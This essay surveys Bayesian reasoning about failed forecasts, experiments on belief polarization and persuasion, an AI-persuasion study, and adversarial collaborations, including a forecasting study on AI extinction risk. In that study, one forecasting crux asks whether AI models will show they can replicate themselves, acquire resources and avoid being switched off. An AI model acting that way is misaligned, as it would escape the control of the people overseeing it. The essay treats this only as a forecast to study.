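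Bayes' rule gives an answer, but it depends on a person's prior probabilities. Suppose a theory holds that AI systems can already do most office work, and the auxiliary assumption is that firms will adopt them quickly. If both are true, office productivity is certain to jump within two years. If either is false, the chance of a jump is 50%. A believer assigns the theory a probability of 0.9, and a doubter assigns it 0.1. Both assign the auxiliary assumption 0.6 and consider it independent of the theory. Two years pass without a jump.

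| | Theory, before | Theory, after | Auxiliary, before | Auxiliary, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believer | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.13 |
| Doubter | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.60 | 0.57 |

The believer starts with a probability of 0.54 that the theory and the auxiliary are both true, 0.36 that only the theory is, 0.06 that only the auxiliary is, and 0.04 that neither is. The failure rules out the first combination. Failure was equally likely under each of the other three, so their relative probabilities stay the same. The probability of the theory therefore falls from 0.90 to 0.36/0.46, or about 0.78, and the probability of the auxiliary falls from 0.60 to 0.06/0.46, or about 0.13.

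Both people multiplied the odds of the theory by 0.4, so they agree about how strongly the failure counts against it. But they are now 44 points apart on how quickly firms adopt software, a question on which they used to agree. The believer only did what Bayes' rule required, but to the doubter she seems to have invented a story about slow firms to save her theory.

The believer and the doubter could repeat the test for decades without changing their probabilities again, because a jump in productivity has a 50 percent chance under each of the three remaining combinations. Checking directly how quickly firms adopted AI would help much more. If firms adopted it quickly, the theory is false, and both people must accept that. If they adopted it slowly, the believer returns to 0.9 and the doubter to 0.1, because the test had no bearing on the theory.

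Each failed prediction should also lower the believer's confidence in her theory, even when she can blame an assumption. Suppose she tests the theory three times, each time relying on a new and independent auxiliary assumption that she gives a probability of 0.6. If every prediction fails, her confidence in the theory should fall from 0.90 to 0.78, then 0.59, then 0.37. Each excuse may be reasonable taken alone, but someone who has made three of them should no longer be at 0.90.

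This way of dividing blame follows a 1979 paper by John Dorling, which Sober (2004) cites among the Bayesian treatments of the problem. Michael Strevens objected in *The Bayesian Treatment of Auxiliary Hypotheses* (2001) that the standard solution begs the question against people who think the problem has no solution. A result can also change confidence in a theory for reasons unrelated to the auxiliary hypothesis. In his example, a brilliant but controversial scientist called Newstein asserts both a theory and a prediction, for reasons nobody else knows. If the prediction comes true, people trust Newstein more and so become more confident in her theory.

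Strevens's own solution isolates the effect of ruling out the combination of theory and auxiliary. That is the only effect in the office work case, so his method gives the same figures. Fitelson and Waterman (2005) replied that his simplification is far stronger than it looks, and *The Quine-Duhem Thesis*, which compares the two solutions, favors Dorling's. Neither solution would reconcile the believer and the doubter, because each solution starts from each person's own priors.

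### Honest revision and evasion

A careful believer and a stubborn one may explain a failed prediction in the same way. The philosopher Imre Lakatos offered a standard for judging such explanations. He described a research programme as a hard core of theory surrounded by a protective belt of auxiliary assumptions, which scientists adjust when predictions fail. An adjustment is progressive if it yields new predictions, some of which come true, and degenerating if it only accommodates the failure. Calculating how to divide the blame for a failure between a theory and its assumptions suggests three more criteria. The forecaster should have stated the assumption beforehand, there should be separate evidence about it, and she should apply the same assumption to both sides. All four criteria are hard to apply in some cases.

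Stating an assumption beforehand, ideally with a probability, limits how much a failed prediction can be blamed on it. If a believer had given quick adoption a probability of 95% instead of 60%, her confidence in her theory would have fallen from 0.90 to 0.31 when the prediction failed. But nobody can list all their assumptions. When Uranus strayed from the orbit astronomers had calculated from Newton's theory, Urbain Le Verrier blamed an unknown planet, and in 1846 observers found Neptune close to where he had said it would be. Gershman cites Neptune as evidence that assumptions added to save a theory can lead to discoveries.

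An assumption can also be so broad that stating it in advance means little. The Marcus who bet against an AI crash said beforehand that if he lost, the cause would probably be something odd, such as fraud. Anyone can check for fraud, but most market crashes involve something odd.

Separate evidence is the most useful of the criteria, as the check on firms showed. *Corroboration and auxiliary hypotheses* (2010) argues that auxiliary assumptions can earn support from tests of their own. McCarthy's excuse for losing his chess bet is a harder case. He said that the programs of 1978 relied on brute force, which was easy to confirm but explains only why Chess 4.7 failed to impress him. The assumption that failed was that researchers would build an intelligent chess program within ten years. That is almost the forecast itself, so evidence that the assumption was false does little to excuse the forecast's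 failure.

Someone can apply an assumption evenly to both sides and still trust a test more after one result than after another. The believer gave quick adoption a probability of 0.60. She would have raised it to 0.74 if productivity had jumped, and she cut it to 0.13 when it didn't jump. She used the same prior and the same rule in both cases, so the difference doesn't show a double standard. A fairer check is whether she would accept the excuse from a rival. If she blames slow firms for her own missed forecast, she must make the same allowance for anyone else whose forecast depended on quick adoption.

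After predicting Neptune, Le Verrier proposed another unseen planet, which became known as Vulcan, to explain an anomaly in Mercury's orbit. Astronomers searched for it for decades without success, and in 1915 Einstein's general relativity explained the orbit without it. Like his first revision, this one made a new prediction that could fail, so it was honest, but it was wrong. Lakatos also accepted that a degenerating programme can recover, and he set no date by which its supporters must give up. The easiest new prediction for a forecaster to make is the old one with a later date, which can still fail but may not do so until after her career has ended.

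### Catching a forecaster who wants to look informed

A forecaster may have no theory to protect and care only about his reputation. In *Merging and Testing Opinions*, Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni (2014) study when a tester can expose him. In their model, each period produces a 0 or a 1. The tester first announces which sequences would discredit each possible forecast, and the forecaster then announces probabilities for the whole infinite sequence. The tester wants an honest expert to have a high chance of passing, say 99%, according to his own forecast.

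If a tester could rely on a forecaster's honesty, she could pick any event he thought very unlikely and reject his forecast if it happened. But an ignorant forecaster can pass her test by choosing his forecast at random. Pomatto and colleagues prove that if he may announce any probabilities that satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice, then for every such test there is a way of randomizing that lets him pass with a probability of almost 99%, whatever happens.

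The proof treats the test as a game between the forecaster and nature. Whatever probabilities nature uses, a forecaster who announced them would pass 99% of the time. A theorem about games then implies that a single method of picking forecasts at random would pass almost as often, whatever those probabilities are, so a forecaster can use it without knowing them.

He loses this protection if he may announce only opinions that would eventually converge with any compatible opinion as shared data accumulate, as in Blackwell and Dubins's theorem. The excluded opinions are mixtures of views that agree on the probability of every finite record and differ only about the infinite future, so no data could ever favour one view over another. A loose analogy is a forecast about the ultimate effects of AI that makes no prediction for any particular year.

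With those opinions excluded, a simple test works. The tester picks one sequence, such as an unbroken run of ones, and rejects the forecaster if the run reaches a length he gave less than a 1% chance. Someone who forecast a fair coin fails after seven ones in a row, which had a chance of 1 in 128. Someone who said ones come up 90% of the time fails after 44. An honest expert has less than a 1% chance of failing, by his own probabilities. An ignorant forecaster can't protect himself by picking at random from a finite list of forecasts, because a long enough run makes every forecast on the list fail.

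But the run of ones may never come, and then he passes. The theorem guarantees that a record exposing him is possible, but not that it is likely. Pomatto and colleagues also show why the tester can't simply use a stricter test. If a test exposed ignorant forecasters on all but a negligible set of sequences, some honest expert would be certain, by his own probabilities, to fail it.

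## Experiments on changing minds with evidence

Many researchers came to expect that shared evidence would drive committed opponents further apart. The best-known support for this view came from an experiment with 48 students at Stanford University.

### The death penalty experiment

Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*, reported the death penalty experiment that Jern and colleagues later modelled. Guess and Coppock (2020) repeated the experiment in *Does Counter-attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, whose appendix gives the original design and results. Lord and colleagues surveyed 151 undergraduates and picked 24 firm supporters and 24 firm opponents of the death penalty. All 48 read the same two invented studies, one finding that it deters murder and the other that it doesn't.

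For each study, the students first read a card stating the result, then a longer account that included criticisms of the method. They rated the study, wrote a short essay explaining their rating, and reported how far their view had shifted on a scale from −8 to 8.

Each side found the study that agreed with it more convincing than the other study, supporters of the death penalty by 3.2 points and opponents by 2.2. Lord and colleagues called this biased assimilation. By the end, supporters reported having moved 1.5 points further in favour of the death penalty, and opponents 1.7 points further against it. The researchers concluded that social science will often "fuel rather than calm the fires of debate".

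When the students knew only the results, both groups reported moving towards whatever each study had found. The study that found deterrence moved supporters by 1.3 points and opponents by 0.4, and the study that found none moved them by −0.7 and −0.9. But after reading the details and criticisms, supporters reported becoming more favourable even in response to the study that found no deterrence, and opponents reported becoming less favourable even in response to the study that found it.

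The criticisms may have given each side grounds to dismiss the unwelcome study. *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (Edwards and Smith, 1996) later reported two experiments in which people spent longer on arguments that conflicted with their beliefs, tried harder to refute them, and judged them to be weaker.

A weakness of the 1979 experiment is that it relied on students' own reports of how their views had changed. Someone who has just written an essay defending her view may feel that she holds it more strongly than before, even if she doesn't. A more direct method is to ask for her opinion before and after, and compare the answers. Guess and Coppock report that no replication using this method has found the two groups moving apart. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) did find polarization over the death penalty, but in people's own reports of how their views had changed.

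Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, distinguished people who moved from a moderate position to an extreme one from people who started out neutral and formed an opinion. They found that people only occasionally became more extreme after reading mixed evidence. A few individuals can become more extreme without the group averages moving apart.

### Adding a comparison group

The 1979 experiment also had no comparison group. Every student read one study on each side, so nobody could tell how they would have answered after reading two favourable studies or two unfavourable ones. Guess and Coppock therefore recruited participants online and randomly assigned them to different combinations of studies modelled on the originals. *Errata*, a later list of corrections to their article, gives the number of participants as 686.

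Of these, 118 read one study on each side, as the Stanford students had. When Guess and Coppock analysed this group using the 1979 method, they found the same effect as in 1979, but larger. Supporters reported moving 2.6 points in favour of the death penalty, and opponents reported moving 3.1 points against it.

Comparing the randomly assigned groups gave a different answer. The corrected estimates suggest that replacing two unfavourable studies with two favourable ones would raise support for the death penalty, on a seven-point scale, by 0.68 points among supporters and 0.23 among opponents. Neither group moved away from the evidence, but the opponents' response was too small to distinguish from no response. The experiment is therefore better evidence against polarization than for persuasion, and Jern and colleagues' models of the 1979 result may explain polarization that mostly didn't happen.

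Biased assimilation, however, replicated well. Supporters among the 118 found the study they agreed with more convincing by 4.1 points, and opponents by 2.2 points. People can evidently rate a study poorly and still move slightly towards its conclusion. Anyone who hears opponents criticize a piece of evidence could easily assume that it had no effect on them.

Guess and Coppock looked for backlash, which they define as a change of opinion opposite to the direction the information supports, on two other issues. One experiment surveyed a nationally representative sample of 2,122 Americans about ten days after the mass shooting in Orlando in June 2016. Some participants saw graphs from an invented article in which states with stricter gun laws had fewer gun deaths and assaults, others saw graphs showing the opposite, and the rest saw no graphs. Support for stricter laws was 69% among those who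 saw no graphs, 72% among those who saw graphs favouring stricter laws and 62% among those who saw the opposite.

The other experiment showed 1,169 people videos about raising the minimum wage. Neither experiment found backlash among supporters or opponents. The one apparent case was among people who said gun control mattered little to them, the group in which backlash would be least expected. They became slightly more favourable to gun control after seeing evidence against it, but Guess and Coppock note that this effect disappears once they adjust for the number of comparisons they made.

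An average can hide backlash in some individuals. If nine people move two points towards the evidence and one moves five points away, the average still moves 1.3 points towards it. Guess and Coppock accept that an experiment like theirs can demonstrate backlash but can never rule it out.

They also describe cases in which other researchers found backlash. In 2010 Nyhan and Reifler reported that some people became more mistaken after reading a correction about weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. Other researchers later ran 36 versions of that experiment on a range of issues, and a correction backfired in only one. But a second study replicated the finding that correcting myths about vaccines made reluctant people less willing to vaccinate. Backlash seems to be rare, so a campaigner who withholds evidence for fear of causing it is probably making a mistake.

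### Moving in parallel

In *Persuasion in Parallel*, Coppock (2021) used 23 survey experiments to argue that parallel updating is the general rule. He pictures the two sides as parallel lines on a graph. Favourable information raises support for a policy at the same rate on both lines, but one line starts much higher.

The minimum wage experiment shows how much disagreement can remain. Participants rated how strongly they favoured raising the minimum wage on a scale from 1 to 7. The first three rows below come from the estimates in *Errata*, which replace a table that the journal misprinted. The last two rows recombine those estimates to show what would happen if the two sides watched different videos.

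| What people watched | Opponents | Supporters | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information | 2.97 | 6.34 | 3.37 |
| Both sides: videos for a rise | 3.83 | 6.63 | 2.80 |
| Both sides: videos against a rise | 2.95 | 5.78 | 2.83 |
| Each side: videos it agrees with | 2.95 | 6.63 | 3.68 |
| Each side: videos it disagrees with | 3.83 | 5.78 | 1.95 |

When both sides watched videos in favour of a rise, both became more favourable, and five sixths of the gap between them remained. Some of the narrowing may be an artefact of the scale, because supporters started at 6.34 and could not go above 7. Opponents rose by almost a point, but the videos did not win them over on average, as their mean stayed just below the middle of the scale.

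The last row shows the largest change. Both sides moved most when they watched videos they disagreed with. If each side had watched only those videos, the gap would have shrunk by about 40%. If each had watched only videos it agreed with, the gap would have grown slightly, though by well within the margin of error. So two groups that respond sensibly to what they see can remain far apart if they see different things.

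Coppock thinks this is one of the two main reasons political groups start so far apart. The other is group cues, from which people learn which side supports a policy but not why they should support it. He treats cues separately from persuasive information, and Guess and Coppock cite research in which cues moved members of rival parties in opposite directions. That exception is important for disputes about AI. An invented article by "Kramer and Perry" isn't labeled as coming from either camp, but in AI disputes people often know which camp a piece of evidence comes from before they know its content.

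### Whether one side moves less

Evidence might move both sides in the same direction but move one much less than the other. Psychologists have argued for decades about whether conservatives are more rigid than liberals, both are equally rigid, or people at the extremes are the most rigid. *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right, symmetry thesis, or rigidity-of-extremes* (Bowes, Clark and colleagues, 2025) brought together researchers who had published in support of each view. They listed 44 ways to measure rigidity and chose how far people change their beliefs when they see evidence, the only measure nobody objected to.

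The two studies had 6,181 American participants in total. Each person rated the accuracy of several political statements from 0 to 100, read evidence supporting each one, and rated it again. The statements came in matched pairs, so that some people read, for example, that the US economy does better under Democratic presidents, while others read that state economies do better under Republican governors. The evidence was a single sentence attributing the finding to a university in the first study and a short blog post in the second.

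Depending on the topic, between 54% and 68% of people rated a statement as more accurate after seeing the evidence, and between 11% and 25% rated it as less accurate. Without a control group that saw no evidence, there is no way to tell how many people lowered their ratings because they reacted against the evidence and how many just gave a slightly different number the second time.

In the first study, liberals moved 20.4 points towards the evidence on average and conservatives moved 17.7. In the second, they moved 14.7 and 12.8. People with more extreme politics also moved a little less, by at most about 1.5 points for each standard deviation of extremity. These differences are small compared with the movement both sides shared. A person's politics is therefore a weak predictor of whether evidence like this will move them, at least for a few minutes. The researchers did not check whether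 the new beliefs lasted.

Bowes and colleagues agree on these numbers but not on what they mean, and each side can reasonably read them as support for its own view. Some had expected conservatives to be more rigid, and when ideology was measured by how people described their own politics, every significant left–right difference went that way. Those who had expected no difference can point out that the effects were smaller than what psychologists conventionally call small, and disappeared when the researchers measured ideology by people's views on particular issues. The team had deliberately set no minimum size for an effect to count. If they had agreed beforehand to treat a gap of less than five points as no difference, the side that expected none would have won.

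### Facts and messengers

Most of these experiments gave everyone the same short text, but a conversation can address each person's particular reasons for a belief. In 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand had believers in conspiracy theories talk with a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, which answered each person's own case with facts and evidence. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) reports that belief fell substantially and durably in the 2024 study.

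But people might have changed their minds because they were talking to a machine. They may see an AI as impartial, or find it less embarrassing to back down in front of one. Boissin and colleagues tested this with 955 people, each of whom described a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief, such as a pseudoscientific one. OpenAI's GPT-4o then argued against it for two rounds. The researchers told some participants they were talking to an AI and others that it was an expert. Separately, they varied whether the model wrote in a neutral or a more human style.

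Neither the label nor the style made a significant difference. Confidence in conspiracy theories fell by 10 points on a 100-point scale, and confidence in the other beliefs fell by 5. The 10-point drop was about 12% of the starting level, so the average believer must have started near 85 and finished near 75. That is a real change for a short conversation, but most of these people would still say they believed the theory.

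Of the participants who were meant to believe the AI was an expert, 45% later wrote something showing they took it for a human, and 21% suspected it was an AI. Excluding those who suspected an AI did not change the result. Many people also dropped out, slightly more of them in the expert group, but the result was the same when the researchers counted all the dropouts as unpersuaded.

Boissin and colleagues conclude that people were persuaded by the facts. Their experiment supports this only indirectly, because it varied the messenger and gave every participant a factual rebuttal. It makes the messenger's identity a less likely explanation, but the question isn't settled. They also cite a working paper by Goel and colleagues in which AI-written corrections persuaded people more when they appeared to come from a human expert. Nor did the experiment test a messenger whom believers knew had argued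 against them for years, and an anonymous expert is fairly easy to trust.

The way people argue may matter more when they know they disagree. In the Reddit debates that Freeborn and colleagues studied, people were more likely to acknowledge a change of view when a reply conceded a point or showed empathy. They were less likely to when a reply attacked their assumptions, and slightly less likely when it relied on logic and evidence. However, repliers may concede more to someone who already seems open to persuasion, and cite statistics to someone who doesn't.

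### A public talk on AI risk

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) measured how an audience at Harvard responded to arguments that AI could destroy humanity. In March 2026, Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. Afterward, the audience asked questions.

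Before and after the event, attendees estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies kept developing it largely unimpeded. They chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60%. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered both times. Their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%: 29 people moved to a higher range, 6 moved to a lower one and 54 stayed in the same range.

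The change depended heavily on how much people said they already knew about the arguments. The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing about them.

| Earlier familiarity | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

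Bayes' rule predicts much the same pattern even if the better-informed people weren't stubborn. Someone who has already adjusted her belief in response to an argument has no reason to adjust it again when she hears it repeated, while the whole talk is new evidence to a newcomer. The newcomers also became more confident in their answers than anyone else did, after an event of about an hour.

Before the talk, people's estimates were not significantly related to their familiarity with the subject. Afterwards, people who were more familiar with it tended to give lower estimates. The talk therefore raised the average estimate but also created a disagreement within the audience. If newcomers and experts started at the same level, they ended about 16 points apart. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to appreciate the counterarguments, such as the idea that language models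 understand human values better because they learn from human writing. But only two experts changed their answers, far too few to establish that experts' estimates fell at all.

The study had no comparison group, and people who have just listened to a speaker may feel some pressure to agree with him, even in an anonymous poll. The organisers asked about familiarity only after the event, so some of those who had changed their minds may have decided in hindsight that they had known little. Soares was both the speaker and an author of the study, although the paper does report the unfavourable result for experts.

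The larger problem for anyone interested in rival camps is that most of the audience already took the risk seriously. Before Soares spoke, 93% of the 89 agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and more than half put the risk at 40% or higher, assuming companies would go largely unimpeded. A 2023 survey asked AI researchers a similar question without that assumption, and the median answer was 5%. Few people in the audience started near that figure. The talk also lasted only an hour, whereas some experts on the two sides have since debated each other for weeks.

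## Adversarial collaborations in science and on AI risk

The opponents in an adversarial collaboration choose their evidence together before any of them has seen it, whereas the audience at Harvard had no say in which evidence it would hear.

### The procedure

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted adversarial collaboration as an alternative to the usual academic exchange of critique, reply and rejoinder. Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman set out a protocol in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (2001). The two sides first agree on a study that could go against either side. Each says which results would change its mind, at least a little, and how it would interpret a result it doesn't expect. A neutral arbiter records these statements so that neither side can remember them differently later.

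The arbiter also controls the data and may publish with only one side if the other drops out. Everyone agrees beforehand to sign a single article whatever the result. If they still disagree, each side adds its own discussion, of a length fixed in advance.

Under the protocol, both sides should assume that the first study will not settle the matter. Each may propose a further experiment, because people tend to notice the flaws in a design just after it produces a result they dislike. This leaves some room to move the goalposts, but whoever moves them has to submit to a new test.

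The same article reports a trial of the method. Kahneman and Amos Tversky had found that many people think a woman called Linda is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible. Ralph Hertwig blamed the ambiguity of the word "and", and thought the error would vanish if researchers asked how many women out of 100 fitted each description. Kahneman and Hertwig, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter, found that asking for numbers did not remove the error by itself. The error disappeared when they used Hertwig's clearer wording and also removed some unrelated filler items. Kahneman and Hertwig accepted these results but explained them differently.

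### What the adversaries say afterwards

In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) asked researchers whether they or their opponents had changed their beliefs. They contacted 87 people from 18 projects, and 29 people from 13 projects answered. About 34% reported a change of belief, 24% reported none, and 41% gave a more complicated answer, for example that the study had shown when each side's intuition holds. One participant thought that people rarely change their minds but "just open them a little wider". Another, whose model the data had supported, said that the other team probably had to change its views but was slow to do so.

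These figures probably make adversarial collaboration look more successful than it is. All 29 respondents came from projects that were published or nearly published, and nobody who had abandoned a project replied. The question also covered both sides, so some who answered yes may have been describing what they think happened to an opponent. Even so, a third is a respectable share among researchers who had already published on one side of the dispute. Most respondents found the work harder than an ordinary project, largely because they had to argue over every choice of method, but serious conflicts were rare.

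### A planned test of two theories of consciousness

The Cogitate Consortium ran one of the largest adversarial collaborations so far and reported it in *Nature* in 2025, in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. According to the workspace theory, a person becomes conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely, a process in which the front of the brain plays a central part. Integrated information theory identifies consciousness with a certain kind of causal integration, which its supporters expect to find mainly at the back of the brain. Leading supporters of both theories agreed on predictions before researchers recorded the brain activity of 256 people looking at pictures for varying lengths of time.

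Some of each theory's predictions were right, but others that were important to the theory were wrong. Workspace theorists had predicted a burst of activity when a picture appeared and another when it vanished, but the second burst was generally missing. Integrated information theorists had predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay synchronised for as long as the picture was visible, but the researchers did not find this.

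The consortium had presented its first results in June 2023. That September, 124 researchers signed an open letter that called integrated information theory pseudoscience. They complained that the experiments tested only some predictions by particular theorists, and that these predictions did not follow from the theory's core ideas. If they were right, the results were weak evidence about the theory, whether its predictions succeeded or failed. In the *Nature* paper, supporters of each theory commented separately on the results, and neither group gave up its theory.

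Robinson, Corcoran and colleagues (2025), who belong to a separate collaboration among supporters of three theories, explain why this problem is hard to avoid in *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*. When theories try to explain different things, an experiment that directly tests one often has little to do with the others. Supporters of the other theories need auxiliary assumptions to predict anything, so they have little confidence in their predictions.

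The planned experiment tests the theory that what people consciously see can change only when they actively look or attend. The theory predicts that a target that has faded from view will reappear sooner to people who move their eyes towards it than to people who keep their eyes still and watch a replay of the same visual input. The two rival theories predict either the same result or no difference, neither with confidence. A failed prediction would therefore be strong evidence against the theory being tested, but a successful one would be only weak evidence against its rivals.

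Robinson and colleagues want the outcome judged only after all the experiments are finished, with each result weighted by how confident the theorists were beforehand. This is fairer than declaring a winner after one experiment, and the confidence ratings make it harder for a theorist to decide afterwards that a failed prediction was never important.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven concerned participants

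The theories of consciousness at least made predictions that a laboratory could test within a few years. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried adversarial collaboration on a dispute about the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100. AI experts and superforecasters had ended far apart on this risk in the institute's 2022 forecasting tournament, and some readers suspected that the two groups had barely engaged with each other. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues reported the follow-up in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* in 2024, and *Risk Analysis* published it in 2025.

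The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had put the risk of extinction below 1% in the tournament and given good reasons. The other eleven, whom the institute called "concerned", were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. To recruit the concerned group, the organisers started with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and looked for people they expected to put the risk above 10%.

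Over eight weeks, both camps argued on an online forum and held fortnightly one-to-one video calls, in which each person had to summarise the other's view before the two looked for cruxes. The sceptics also read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky on why this may be the most important century, and most of them questioned AI risk experts in three seminars. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31.

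Everyone forecast whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as either human extinction or a collapse that began before 2100. A collapse meant that the population stayed below one million, or the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

| | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
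| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

The gap between the medians fell from about 25 percentage points to 20. Measured in odds, the concerned median fell from about 333 times the sceptical median to about 208 times. The two camps converged on both measures, but they did not persuade each other of much. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs. Three of the six said that governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously in the months after GPT-4 came out, and one of them went from 60% to 30%. Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered them, one made no change and one corrected a typing error.

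### Understanding without agreement

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement. One was that the participants had not engaged enough or had not understood each other. To check this, the researchers asked everyone at the end to list the best arguments on both sides.

Each camp could describe the other's arguments mostly accurately. Participants concerned about AI risk correctly reported the sceptics' views that extinction would require many things to go wrong, that killing every human is hard, and that the case for high risk is mostly theoretical. Sceptics could explain why the other camp thought it difficult to give AI systems safe goals, and why competition might make AI companies careless.

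Rosenberg and colleagues call this moderate evidence against the explanation in their summary but strong evidence in their conclusion. "Moderate" seems right, because listing an argument is easier than seeing why somebody finds it convincing. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary also noticed that the sceptics, in describing the concerned camp's views, left out the first argument on that camp's own list, which was that many things must go right for humanity to survive.

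### How to measure a crux

Another possible explanation was that the camps expected different things to happen in the next few years. If so, events by 2030 should bring them closer. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes, and the organisers turned the best into forecasting questions. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and, if it happened, how high they would put the risk by 2100.

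Call the catastrophe U and the possible crux C. The first measure, *value of information*, is how much a person expects to learn about U from finding out whether C happens. It uses a standard measure of the distance between two probabilities, the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(p, q) = p × log(p/q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

This is the accuracy, on a logarithmic scoring rule, that someone would expect to lose by forecasting q when she should have forecast p. The logarithms are to base 10. Then:

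value of information = P(C) × KL(P(U if C), P(U)) + P(not C) × KL(P(U if not C), P(U))

Suppose Alice gives the catastrophe a 20% chance. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI systems will show a dangerous ability by 2030. Her estimate would rise to 28% if they do and fall to 15.7% if they don't. The divergences for these two outcomes are 0.0080 and 0.0027, so the value of information is 0.35 × 0.0080 + 0.65 × 0.0027, or about 0.0045. Learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would be worth 0.217 to her, so this question provides about 2% of the maximum, which is typical of the better questions for the concerned camp.

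The second measure, *value of discrimination*, is how much a question should narrow the gap between two people:

value of discrimination = D now − (P(C) × D if C + P(not C) × D if not C)

D is their disagreement, the sum of the divergences KL(a, b) and KL(b, a), where a and b are their probabilities for U. This sum equals the gap between their probabilities multiplied by the gap between their log-odds, so D combines the two scales on which camps can look closer or further apart. Because the two people usually disagree about P(C) as well, the formula uses the geometric mean of their odds for C as a compromise. A positive result marks a convergent crux, and a negative one marks a divergent crux, which should push them further apart.

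The best convergent crux was whether, by the end of 2030, METR (an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities) or a similar group would conclude that leading models can plan their own replication, acquire resources and avoid being switched off "in the wild". In the pair in the middle of the rankings, a sceptic with the alias Blake gave this a 15% chance and a concerned participant called Yael gave it 31.5%. The compromise between their forecasts is about 22%.

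| | Weight | Blake's risk | Yael's risk | Gap | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points | 0.493 |
| METR finds the abilities | 22% | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points | 0.696 |
| METR doesn't find them | 78% | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points | 0.401 |

The weighted average of the last two values of D is about 0.466, a little over 5% below its starting value. Rosenberg and colleagues convert this drop to 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points. Averaging the gaps directly in percentage points gives about 1.0.

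### Why the best question closes so little

Sceptics this confident can expect their estimates to change very little. Since nobody can expect her own belief to rise on average, someone at 0.1% can assign at most a 10% chance to ending up at 1%. Blake would move by only 0.02 percentage points, so nearly all the narrowing has to come from Yael.

But when Yael's possible updated forecasts are weighted by her own 31.5% chance of a worrying result, they average 22.9%, the same as her starting forecast, so she should expect almost no narrowing. Blake thinks a worrying result is less likely, so he should expect Yael's forecast to drop and the gap to shrink by about 1.8 points. The official figure lies between these two expectations, and it is above zero almost entirely because Yael and Blake disagree about what METR will find.

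Other pairs disagreed much more about the finding. Riley, who was concerned, gave it a 55% chance, and the sceptic Flint gave it 1%. Resolving the same question should remove 23% of their disagreement.

The strongest divergent crux by 2030 works the same way in reverse. The question is whether at least three of five named researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, will say that they have halved their estimates of the risk. Riley gives this a 20% chance and would lower a 30% risk estimate to 15% if it happened, or raise it to about 34% if it didn't. The sceptic, Claire, gives it a 1% chance and would keep a risk estimate of 0.0000001% either way. Here the sceptic thinks the reassuring outcome is unlikely, so the expected disagreement grows by about a tenth.

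Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate an ideal crux with two imaginary people who put the risk of catastrophe at 1% and 40%. Both think catastrophe is very likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030 and very unlikely otherwise, so learning whether that growth happens would remove more than 99% of their disagreement. The real camps had no such question, perhaps because 2030 is too early to reveal much about 2100, or perhaps because nobody thought of the right one.

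The 5% also applies to one question at a time, and the organisers did not ask what people would think if several surprising things happened together. The answers would overlap, since an AI that can evade shutdown is probably good at other worrying things, but all the answers known by 2030 could still close more of the gap than any single one.

### Which questions moved which side

The table gives median answers for some of the questions. The medians in a row can come from different people, so they don't always average out as one person's forecasts would.

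| By 2030 | Concerned: chance | Concerned: risk if yes / if no | Sceptics: chance | Sceptics: risk if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds the three abilities | 25% | 25% / 23% | 1% | 1% / 0.1% |
| Three of five alignment researchers halve their estimates | 20% | 6% / 32% | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| Experts see a workable solution to alignment in theory | 5% | 2% / 24% | 5% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
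| Major powers declare war on each other for a year or more | 11.5% | 40% / 19% | 2% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction risk at 5% or more | 30% | 28% / 17% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Superforecasters expect technology able to cause extinction by 2100 | 40% | 25% / 25% | 20% | 0.75% / 0.19% |
| US growth averages at least 4% a year from 2023 | 25% | 25% / 25% | 10% | 0.1% / 0.1% |

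Each camp's most informative question was whether people like its own members would change their minds. Most participants probably meant to treat such a change as evidence rather than to follow the crowd. If people whose reasoning you trust become alarmed, they have probably seen something alarming. But the median sceptic would learn nothing from alignment researchers changing their minds. The sceptic Gus said that if those researchers don't convince him now, he isn't sure he should change his mind just because they change theirs.

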